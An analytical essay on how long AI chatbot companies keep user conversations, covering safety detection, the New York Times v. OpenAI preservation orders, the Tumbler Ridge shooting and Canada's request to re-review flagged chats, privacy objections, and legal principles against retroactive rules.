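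In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. It promised not to transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. Adult users' data goes to the buyer with the service, including any old chats that Character.AI still held when it ran out of money.

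## The case for keeping conversations longer

Deleting chats early protects users, but it also destroys records that other people may need. Safety teams use old chats to find misuse that builds up slowly. People who were harmed may need proof of what a chatbot told someone, and regulators, researchers and courts want to check how the systems behaved. People disagree about how well a company could meet each of these needs if it kept less data or kept it for less time.

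### Slow misuse and linked accounts

When Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in 2025, it gave safety as one of its reasons, telling users that their chats would make its detection systems "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations". Reducing false flags is a reason to keep harmless chats as well as dangerous ones. For example, a classifier needs training examples of fiction to distinguish a novelist's murder scene from a murder plan.

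Another argument for keeping conversations longer is that a harmful operation may be hard to recognise from any one chat. The companies' reports on misuse they have stopped support this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia and very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers used a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API account to write adverts for a fake dating service, run an automated receptionist, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produce daily reports that put a price on each victim. Much of this would look like office work to a reviewer who saw one request at a time. Together, the accounts revealed a business that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

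Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help and that the people behind it had run many others before. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a group of accounts that ran fake online personas revealed its security precautions in work reports it had asked ChatGPT to polish.

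Some groups return after a company shuts down their operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the same actor ran an influence operation that Anthropic exposed earlier that year and one that OpenAI had shut down in 2024. OpenAI made the connection after reading Anthropic's account. It also found that persistent groups sometimes change their behaviour, so a list of last year's warning signs may not be enough to recognise them.

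Someone who favours strict limits could accept all this and still question whether a company needs to keep everybody's chats. It could keep flagged chats for two years, delete the rest after a month, and set aside a small de-identified sample to train its classifiers. Much of the evidence above fits that plan. When OpenAI bans an account for running a scam, it has already flagged that account's chats, so it would still have them if the same people returned within two years.

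The plan fails for chats that become suspicious only later. Someone may ask for help with a routine status report in March, and a related account may do something alarming in June. Under a one-month rule, the company would already have deleted the March chat. Small samples also contain too few examples of rare harms. If one chat in 100,000 involves a certain kind of abuse, a random sample of a million contains about ten examples, which is too few to train a classifier well.

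These cases are good reasons to keep some unflagged chats for months, but weaker reasons to keep them for five years, because the longest gap is about a year and involves people OpenAI had already caught. Companies also choose which cases to publish, so the reports can't show how often old chats are useless.

### Evidence for people who were harmed

A family that sues over a death usually has to prove what the chatbot said. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and built their lawsuit against OpenAI on them. A victim who never had access to the user's account can't get the conversations this way.

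In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police about the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province had asked for the chats and that OpenAI had refused. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders rejected the advice, but no court has tested this allegation. The chats would help a judge decide how clear the danger was, and they could help OpenAI as easily as the province.

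Sharma's complaint is about access to records, and storing them longer does not guarantee that claimants can obtain them. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia, partly because many of the witnesses and records are there.

A company could meet much of this need without keeping everyone's chats for years. It could preserve an account's records as soon as it learns of a death or serious injury, and keep flagged chats in any case. Saved chats already last until the user deletes them, so claimants mainly lose temporary or deleted chats.

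A company can preserve only the conversations it still has when it learns of a harm. A bereaved family may take months to discover that a chatbot was involved, and California gives people two years to sue over a wrongful death. Keeping only flagged chats also fails when the claim is that the company should have flagged a chat and didn't, because that chat would have been deleted. Keeping a classifier's score after deleting the chat is a poor substitute, because a judge could not check the score.

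Deleted chats are the hardest case. A user may delete a chat to hide something shameful but harmless, or to hide a plan to hurt somebody, and the company usually can't tell which without reading it. A longer delay before erasure would help some victims, but it would also mean less privacy for every user who deletes something for an ordinary reason.

### Records for regulators and researchers

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set different rules. The logs help providers notice when a system becomes dangerous, and national authorities can ask to see them.

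"High-risk" is a legal category based mainly on what a system is for. One group, listed in Annex III of the Act, covers stand-alone systems in sensitive areas:

- biometric identification and critical infrastructure
- education, including systems that mark exams or decide admissions
- hiring and the management of workers
- essential services, such as credit scoring and eligibility for benefits
- policing, migration, courts and elections

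The other group is AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A general chatbot that helps people write emails or talk about their marriages is in neither group. But if an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, the ranking system may be high-risk. The duty also applies to records of events in the system's operation, which need not include the full text of a conversation.

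The EU has postponed the duty, so the six-month minimum does not bind anyone yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

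People who want longer storage can cite the Act as evidence that lawmakers thought a month was too short for tracing failures. If a rejected job applicant complains after four months, a regulator could use the log to see what the system did. But the Act requires logs only for uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their freedom, so it gives little support for storing everyone's casual chats.

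Researchers often need less than regulators do. For a study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI de-identified a million messages, and nobody on the research team was allowed to read them. De-identified messages that researchers can't read are enough to count how often people ask for help with homework or cooking, but not for outsiders to check the company's own tools. To measure how often a classifier wrongly flags a joke as a threat, somebody independent has to read a sample of the jokes. The sample can be small and closely guarded, but it must contain real text, including some from chats the classifier did not flag.

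### The New York Times v. OpenAI

Courts have done the most to make an AI company keep conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles in their AI products. A dozen similar cases reached Judge Sidney Stein's Manhattan courtroom in April 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main question is whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The publishers also want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users, and the chat logs can help them find out.

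The dispute about deletion in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* began in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May, she had received no assurance that OpenAI would do so without an order, and the news organisations had told her that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

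The order covered most consumer accounts and API customers without a zero-retention contract, but exempted the versions of ChatGPT for large businesses and universities. A few days later Wang refused to reconsider it, and Stein upheld it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference is weak, since people delete chats for many reasons. A better reason for the order is that deletion might skew the evidence. If users who get round a newspaper's paywall delete chats more often than others, the surviving chats understate how often people get round it.

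The two sides agreed to end the order that autumn. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) sets out the terms that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data had ended on 26 September, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside, apart from chats from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from certain accounts identified by the plaintiffs' web domains. Lightcap says a small, audited legal and security team controls the stored data and can use it only to meet legal obligations.

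### Twenty million chats

Preserving chats is different from handing them over. The news organisations first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. They eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed. In October 2025 the parties disagreed over whether the plaintiffs should receive the whole sample or only the conversations that mentioned their work.

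OpenAI (2025) argued for the narrower option in a brief that December. It proposed finding relevant chats with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in the plaintiffs' articles. For everything else, the parties could use classifiers to count what people do with ChatGPT without reading the conversations. OpenAI cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of chats were relevant to their works. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

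OpenAI also warned that removing names doesn't make a chat private. A message about someone's immigration status or a secret trading strategy is still sensitive. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters worked out who one of them was. OpenAI added that Wang had protected the Times' own ChatGPT logs from disclosure and had not explained why strangers' chats deserved less protection.

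Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. American judges have to weigh the relevance of evidence against the burden of producing it. The chats that copied articles were relevant to the publishers' claims. Wang found that the millions of other chats were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair-use defence relies partly on what people do with ChatGPT when they aren't reading the news.

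Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found the safeguards sufficient. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the parties could do with the material. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court protected wiretapped phone calls. Stein replied that ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, while the callers had been recorded in secret.

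Stein also found that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome option or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's. Under the European necessity test, the existence of a less burdensome option could have decided the case. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein held only that Wang's orders were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", so he might not have made the same choice himself.

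Other judges can now use this reasoning against users. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged Confirmed* (2026) describes a later New York ruling on whether a person's exchanges with an AI tool were confidential. The court cited Stein's decision for the point that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily disclose to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. On this view, long storage weakens users' legal claim to privacy in their chats.

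### Older chats and hidden evidence

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these came from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They are the best example in the case of why age can matter, since newer logs can't replace them as evidence of what ChatGPT did before the filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered", and says that the parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting.

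The news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July. A lawyer for the Daily News accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The plaintiffs say OpenAI deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). According to a Russian technology site, they also say OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*).

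In September both sides asked Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and he had not yet ruled when Hendrix wrote a few days later.

Whoever is right about the sanctions, the dispute shows a weakness in the proposal to produce only matching chats. OpenAI would search its own systems, and the plaintiffs would have to trust that the search was complete. N-gram matching also finds copied wording more easily than paraphrases that convey an article's substance. An independent expert could instead run the searches inside OpenAI's systems and show the plaintiffs only the results. That would deal with much of the mistrust while exposing fewer private conversations.

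The Times lawsuit is weaker support for keeping every chat in advance. Judges can impose a legal hold when a dispute arises, and Wang's order shows how broad one can be. A hold can't recover chats that have already been deleted, however. The Times sued about a year after ChatGPT's launch, so if OpenAI had erased every chat after 30 days, nearly all of that first year's evidence would have been gone before the lawsuit began. But almost any record might matter to some future lawsuit, so a rule based on that possibility would never let a company delete anything.

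### American orders and European deletion rights

Wang's order put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, for example when the company no longer needs it. A company can refuse if a legal obligation requires it to keep the data, but the obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an order from a judge in Manhattan doesn't qualify.

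OpenAI could also have tried to rely on the exception for data necessary for legal claims. It would have had to argue that a copyright case in New York made it necessary to keep the deleted chats of, say, a teacher in Portugal who had never asked about the news. The exception is easier to apply when a company keeps particular records that are likely to be relevant. Giving European chats to the plaintiffs would have raised another problem, because the GDPR restricts transfers outside the EU, and a foreign court's order is not sufficient grounds by itself.

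The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that an American judge can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it. Maatman and colleagues conclude from Wang's orders that conflicting privacy laws alone don't excuse a company for deleting evidence, and that it should separate the data instead. Separating a chat limits who can see it but doesn't fulfill a person's request to have it erased.

In a list of questions and answers for users, Lightcap raised whether the order violated the GDPR, but answered only that OpenAI had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The October agreement removed the immediate conflict by excluding chats from Europe, but it left users elsewhere with less protection. If an American and a German each deleted a chat on the same day in June 2025, the American's could still be in OpenAI's legal store that winter, while OpenAI no longer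 had to keep the German's.

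## The case for applying new safety rules to old conversations

A company that keeps old conversations can review them under new safety rules. Few people asked whether it should until February 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker in a Canadian mass shooting from ChatGPT months earlier but had not told the police. It added that it would report the same account under its newer rules. A Canadian minister then asked the company to apply those rules to a year of earlier cases.

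### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose user had written about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. Some safety staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

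BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A user could write at length about shooting people and still fall below it if reviewers saw no sign of a real plan to act soon. OpenAI set the threshold high because it believed too many referrals can do harm, for example when police turn up unannounced at a young person's home, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

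On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The user then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before dying by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

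OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, the company also found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed. In September the magazine Mother Jones published the first detailed description of what both accounts contained. Its reporter, Mark Follman, found far more violent material than the public had known of, and exchanges that continued until the day of the attack. Vennavally-Rao reports that Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer.

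### OpenAI's looser criteria

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to them that reviewers in June 2025 had not found "credible and imminent planning", and that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible with the help of experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers now recognise that a user may be about to commit an attack without ever discussing "the target, means, and timing". Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it discovered the account today.

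The threshold is still an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now find such a risk on less explicit evidence. A user who keeps talking about killing classmates but never mentions a day or a weapon might meet that threshold.

O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", so it started before the shooting. The letter gives no date for the new criteria. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI didn't provide one when its reporters asked. If the criteria changed before 10 February, OpenAI would for a time have reported a new account like this one while leaving the old one alone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge".

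### The request to look back

On 4 March Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, held a video call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Solomon said in a statement afterwards that he had asked OpenAI to apply the new standards "retroactively and review previously flagged cases", and that Altman had confirmed this was under way (reproduced in Tumbler RidgeLines, *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*). *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that Solomon wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer each one to the RCMP.

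This was a request for a re-review, not a re-scan, and its one-year look-back window included June 2025.

OpenAI has been less definite about what it agreed to. Its spokesperson told BetaKit that Altman and Solomon had discussed stronger referral criteria, but did not specifically confirm the retroactive part (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). The company declined to comment on the request when Osman asked.

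On 14 April Solomon told senators that OpenAI "had to relook at their past year and reassess their flags" (Senate of Canada, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister did not tell them whether OpenAI had finished or what it had found. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Canadian government appears to have published any results, so outsiders don't know how many cases the company reopened or whether it reported anyone to the police as a result.

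Altman had also promised Solomon a report on OpenAI's new systems for identifying high-risk offenders and banned users who return. Solomon wanted the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine it. On 10 April he announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But by the end of the month he was telling reporters that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", as quoted in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. Neither OpenAI's report nor an assessment by the institute seems to be public.

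Legal proceedings may reveal more. British Columbia's September 2026 lawsuit concerns the original decision in June 2025. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", Weichel reports. Even if the province wins, the court may never decide whether a company has to reopen old cases when its criteria change. The province's chief coroner has announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). The privacy commissioner is also investigating and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October the company asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

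### The argument from present danger

Solomon's public statements describe the re-review without defending it at any length. The best defence runs in four steps:

1. The words are old, but the danger they point to may exist now.
2. The company already knows about it, because it flagged the conversation.
3. The old threshold was a mistake, and it was never a promise to users.
4. A company that leaves a known warning alone has made a choice and is responsible for it.

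A company makes a referral to prevent future harm, and an old conversation can still reveal a present danger. Similarly, if a hospital learned to recognise an early sign of cancer and rechecked last year's scans, few patients would object that the scans were older than the discovery. In Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the killings, so a report made at any point in between would still have concerned a real danger.

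But anger, unlike a tumour, often goes away by itself. Someone who wrote about killing a former partner after a break-up in May might have forgotten it by the following March. The Tumbler Ridge case can't show how long threats usually last, since people know about it only because the danger persisted.

A reviewer who opens an old case could ask whether the new criteria would have led to a referral at the time, or whether the person seems dangerous today. Solomon worded the request as the first question, but the argument from present danger supports asking only the second. The difference matters under a standard that requires *imminent* risk, because a message from last summer is poor evidence that somebody will attack next week. OpenAI would need further signs, such as a plan for a future date or a newer account belonging to the same person.

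Banned users are the hardest to judge in this way because the company receives no more messages from them unless they come back and the company notices. The police can find out things that OpenAI can't, such as whether there are guns in the house or whether officers have been there before. That is a reason to refer serious cases to them even when reviewers are unsure whether the user is still a danger. It also means that officers may knock on someone's door when their only information is a message from a year ago.

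Reviewing the June account again would have required little new intrusion by OpenAI, because its staff had already read the messages and argued about them. A report to the police, however, would have been a much greater intrusion.

But "flagged" can mean much less than this. Solomon told the senators that AI companies process 2.5 billion messages a day. If classifiers flagged one in 100,000, that would be 25,000 a day, or about nine million a year, and human reviewers could not have read them all carefully. For the messages they didn't, the company has some text and a score, which hardly amounts to knowing about a danger. The claim is most convincing for the much smaller number of cases in which staff considered calling the police.

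In the letter, O'Leary credits the change to "continued learnings" and does not call the old threshold a mistake. Narcity quotes Solomon as saying that OpenAI has admitted it failed to report a threat and has apologised. The killings alone don't show that the old threshold was too high, because any workable threshold will miss some dangerous people. Needless police visits do real harm, so one would also need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anybody.

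The reason for the change is better evidence. People who plan violence don't necessarily tell a chatbot the date, so reviewers who look for a target, a means and a time will miss some of them. This flaw was visible before the shooting, and OpenAI was already consulting experts on its criteria by then.

The claim that the threshold was not a promise is mostly right. Reviewers used it to decide when to call the police, and OpenAI's usage policy already forbade the conversations in question. Still, OpenAI has described the threshold in public, and a user could reasonably take that description to mean how private a chat would remain. This problem grows as companies become more open, because users can more easily rely on a threshold that a company has published and explained.

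If OpenAI had adopted its new criteria in November 2025 and spent December rereading the accounts it had banned for violent content since the spring, it would have reached the June account about two months before the attack. The police might not have prevented the attack, but they would have known about the user. Without a re-review, the company treats two equally dangerous people differently because one of them wrote before the criteria changed.

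A company can be responsible for what it chooses without being under a legal duty to act. Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police, as Global News notes. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) calls for Parliament to create such a duty. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients they believe pose a serious threat.

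Banking also offers a precedent for reviewing old records. When a bank has neglected its reporting duties, American regulators sometimes order it to search old transactions and file the reports it missed, as they did with TD Bank in 2024. But TD Bank had broken rules that already applied to it, while OpenAI would be reopening cases it may have decided correctly under its rules at the time. The precedent therefore supports only part of what Solomon asked for.

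The argument also needs a limit, because a company could never stop searching if every unexamined conversation counted as a choice to ignore danger. Reviewers who spend a week on last year's cases have less time for this week's, in which a threat is more likely to still be active. A company could therefore start with the newest cases and those on which its own staff disagreed. OpenAI could probably list the accounts that its reviewers wanted to report but its managers did not. If British Columbia's allegations are right, that list would include the June account.

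### Serious threats, minor rules and unflagged chats

The argument is strongest for re-reviewing serious threats of violence. People could die, someone at the company has already read the messages, and a user already banned for violent content has less reason to be surprised by further scrutiny.

The case for applying new rules to old conversations is weak when the rules are minor. Suppose a company tightens its policy on sexual fiction in March and reviews stories that its classifiers flagged the previous autumn. Those stories endanger nobody now, and banning their authors would prevent very little harm. Some lesser offences, such as small-scale fraud, continue over time. But a fraudster who is still active will produce new messages, and the company can act on those without reopening the old ones.

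A re-scan for serious threats is harder to assess. A company can't ignore a warning it has never noticed, but if it has a classifier able to find planned attacks, leaving it switched off is a choice. However, a re-scan of a year of ChatGPT conversations would include hundreds of millions of people who have given OpenAI no reason for suspicion. The EU's Court of Justice objected to this same feature of the telephone records laws. The value of such a search depends on how much danger it would find and how many innocent people it would wrongly flag.

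The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to re-scans too. If OpenAI's systems never flagged that account, a re-review of flagged cases would have missed it, and only a new search could have found it. But OpenAI could have run its new classifier only on accounts linked to people it had already banned for violence, for example through a shared device or phone number. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users in any case. Unlike a general re-scan, one limited to those users' accounts would be linked to a threat, although it could include an innocent sibling who shared the family computer.

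### Objections from privacy advocates

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed lower reporting thresholds shortly before Solomon asked for the re-review. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks OpenAI "should be judged based on its processes" and on whether it followed them. Geist warns that if companies report too readily, users could face police investigations or worse over things they wrote in private. A re-review makes this risk more immediate because it applies the lower threshold to a year of cases at once.

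A company can re-review old conversations without blaming anyone. Geist's point about process is a good argument against blame: if OpenAI followed a reasonable procedure in June 2025, it would be unfair to condemn its reviewers for an attack they didn't foresee. But a doctor who made a sensible diagnosis last year should still call the patient when new knowledge shows that it was probably wrong.

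The warning about needless police visits is harder to answer. A company could reduce the risk by reopening only conversations that involve threats to life, requiring some sign that the danger continues, and having a specialist in threat assessment check each case before a referral. Police would still visit some harmless people. Whether the re-review is worth that harm depends on its error rates, which OpenAI hasn't published.

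Geist also compares chatbots with email. He told BetaKit that people would hesitate to let Google monitor their messages and report on them, and that chatbots are not very different. The commentator Amber Mac replied that they are different, because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and persuasive, and both qualities could be deadly "in the wrong hands". This is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT writes, but a weaker reason to report what users write, since a confession is equally private whether or not the listener is agreeable. A better reply to Geist is that people had already reviewed the June account, so reopening it required no new monitoring.

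Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media and technology at McGill University, accepts the privacy concerns but notes that companies already monitor chats without regulation, and that the public doesn't know how or on what terms (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). A ban on re-reviews would leave this monitoring in place and only prevent companies from correcting its mistakes.

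Civil-liberties groups are more worried about the state. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, argues that the proposals made since the shooting could bring Canadians' private exchanges with AI under government surveillance and control. It also argues that they threaten the rights to privacy and free expression in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that privacy becomes less important relative to safety after every horrific event, because "there's always some other reason" to get at people's data.

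Cavoukian's worry applies to re-reviews. A company that has reopened a year of threats for one minister will find it harder to refuse the next, who may ask about drugs or protests. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of Parliament, has proposed an online harms bill under which a judge would decide whether personal information should be accessed. Solomon's request involved no judge. The minister made it in a call with the company's chief executive while the government was considering new laws for the industry. A supporter of re-reviews can accept much of this criticism. Before anyone asks, a company could adopt a written rule that it will reopen only threats to life, and only for a fixed period, and could let an outside body check that it complies.

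Geist would rather start by having companies publish their standards for escalating a case and report each year how often they disclose information to the police. Solomon has also complained about the lack of openness, telling reporters in April that the government didn't understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold". OpenAI could say how many cases it reopened after the March call, how old they were and how many it sent to the RCMP, without identifying any users.

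## The case for applying new rules only to new conversations

Solomon asked OpenAI to apply new criteria to messages that people had already written. Opponents can appeal to non-retroactivity, the principle that the rules in force when someone acted should decide the consequences. On a strict version, a safety rule adopted in March covers only conversations from March onwards, and the company handles conversations from the previous October under the rules it had then.

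Lawyers have argued about retroactive rules for centuries, so much of the reasoning comes from disputes about crimes, taxes and wine imports. The closest parallels to a chatbot company's terms are American cases about businesses that rewrote their privacy policies.

### Fuller's argument

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller gives one of the best-known philosophical versions of this argument. He describes an imaginary king, Rex, who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex decides to judge each year's disputes after the year is over, because he will understand them better with hindsight. His subjects object that they need to know the rules beforehand so they can act on them.

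Fuller also thought that law involves a kind of bargain. The government publishes its rules and assures people that it will judge them by those rules if they obey. If it later judges them by different rules, they have gained nothing by obeying and have less reason to obey next time.

Fuller called the eight requirements the "internal morality of law", an idea that *Declaring Law* (2025) describes as controversial. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a wicked government could satisfy them all. This is an objection to calling the requirements a morality, and it doesn't affect the practical point that nobody can obey a rule that does not exist yet.

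Suppose a novelist sees in October that a chatbot's usage policy allows violent fiction, and drafts a murder scene with the chatbot's help. In March the company forbids graphic violence and bans everyone whose stored chats contain it. The novelist had no way to comply. Long retention makes this worse. If a company keeps chats for five years and applies every new rule to all of them, users have to guess what it will forbid in that time.

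Fuller accepted some retroactive laws. When things go wrong, Fuller wrote, "we sometimes have to stop and turn about and pick up the pieces", a passage that *Judicial Review of Retroactive Rulemaking* uses as its epigraph. In one of Fuller's examples, a new law makes marriages invalid unless the certificate carries a special stamp. The government's printing press breaks down, so no stamps are available, and couples who have never heard of the law keep marrying. At its next session, the legislature passes a retroactive law to make their marriages valid.

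Supporters of re-reviews could say that OpenAI would also be correcting an earlier failure, since its old criteria had missed a killer. But the marriage law lifts a burden from people who did nothing wrong, while a re-review may send the police to somebody's home. Fuller also discussed a case that shows a retroactive law can correct an irregularity and still be monstrous. In 1934 Hitler had dozens of people killed without trial, and the German government then passed a law declaring the killings lawful.

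### Bans on retroactive punishment

The principle is strictest in criminal law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids courts to convict people of acts that were not crimes at the time, or to give them a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. It makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations, such as war crimes. Governments can't suspend Article 7 even in wartime.

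Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the same protections and adds that if a later law sets a lighter penalty, the court must apply it. A new rule may therefore apply to past acts when it helps the accused.

Kahan's *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking* sets out the usual reasons for banning retroactive criminal laws. The bans give people fair notice, which helps them run their own lives, and they stop officials from punishing conduct that the officials dislike but no law forbids. Chat logs increase the risk of such punishment, because anyone who can search years of a person's private conversations will probably find something that a new rule could condemn.

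The US Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal laws. Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* explains that the Supreme Court limited this ban mostly to penal laws in *Calder v. Bull* (1798). Article 7 is limited to penalties too, but the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to Germany's preventive detention of offenders, as Pösl and Dürr describe in *Germany's System of Preventive Detention*.

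Article 7 still protects chatbot users after a company refers them to the police. If a company applies a new reporting threshold to an October conversation and refers it to the police in March, a court can convict the user only of something that was already a crime in October. But the user may still lose the account or have to explain the conversation to police officers at home, and Article 7 doesn't generally prevent either.

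### Racke and legitimate expectations

Outside criminal law, European judges sometimes allow retroactive rules. In their leading case, a German firm called Racke had to pay an import charge on Yugoslav wine it took out of its customs warehouse in March 1973. Exchange rates had moved sharply early that year, and a European Commission regulation had extended import charges meant to stop currency changes from disrupting farm trade to more products. The regulation reached the public on 12 March but applied from 26 February.

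In *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979), the European Court of Justice set out the rule that EU judges still use. In general, the principle of legal certainty prevents a measure from taking effect before its publication. An exception is possible if the measure's purpose demands it and the authorities respect "the legitimate expectations of those concerned". *Das Rückwirkungsverbot in der Rechtsprechung des EuGH*, a German paper on the court's case law, calls this the Racke formula and contrasts it with the court's absolute ban on retroactive criminal laws.

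The court ruled against Racke, holding that traders had to expect new charges when currencies moved and that the Commission had taken special steps to tell the industry. The regulation was also retroactive by only two weeks. Even so, the German finance minister waived the charges on newly covered goods from 26 February to 8 March, to remove any doubt.

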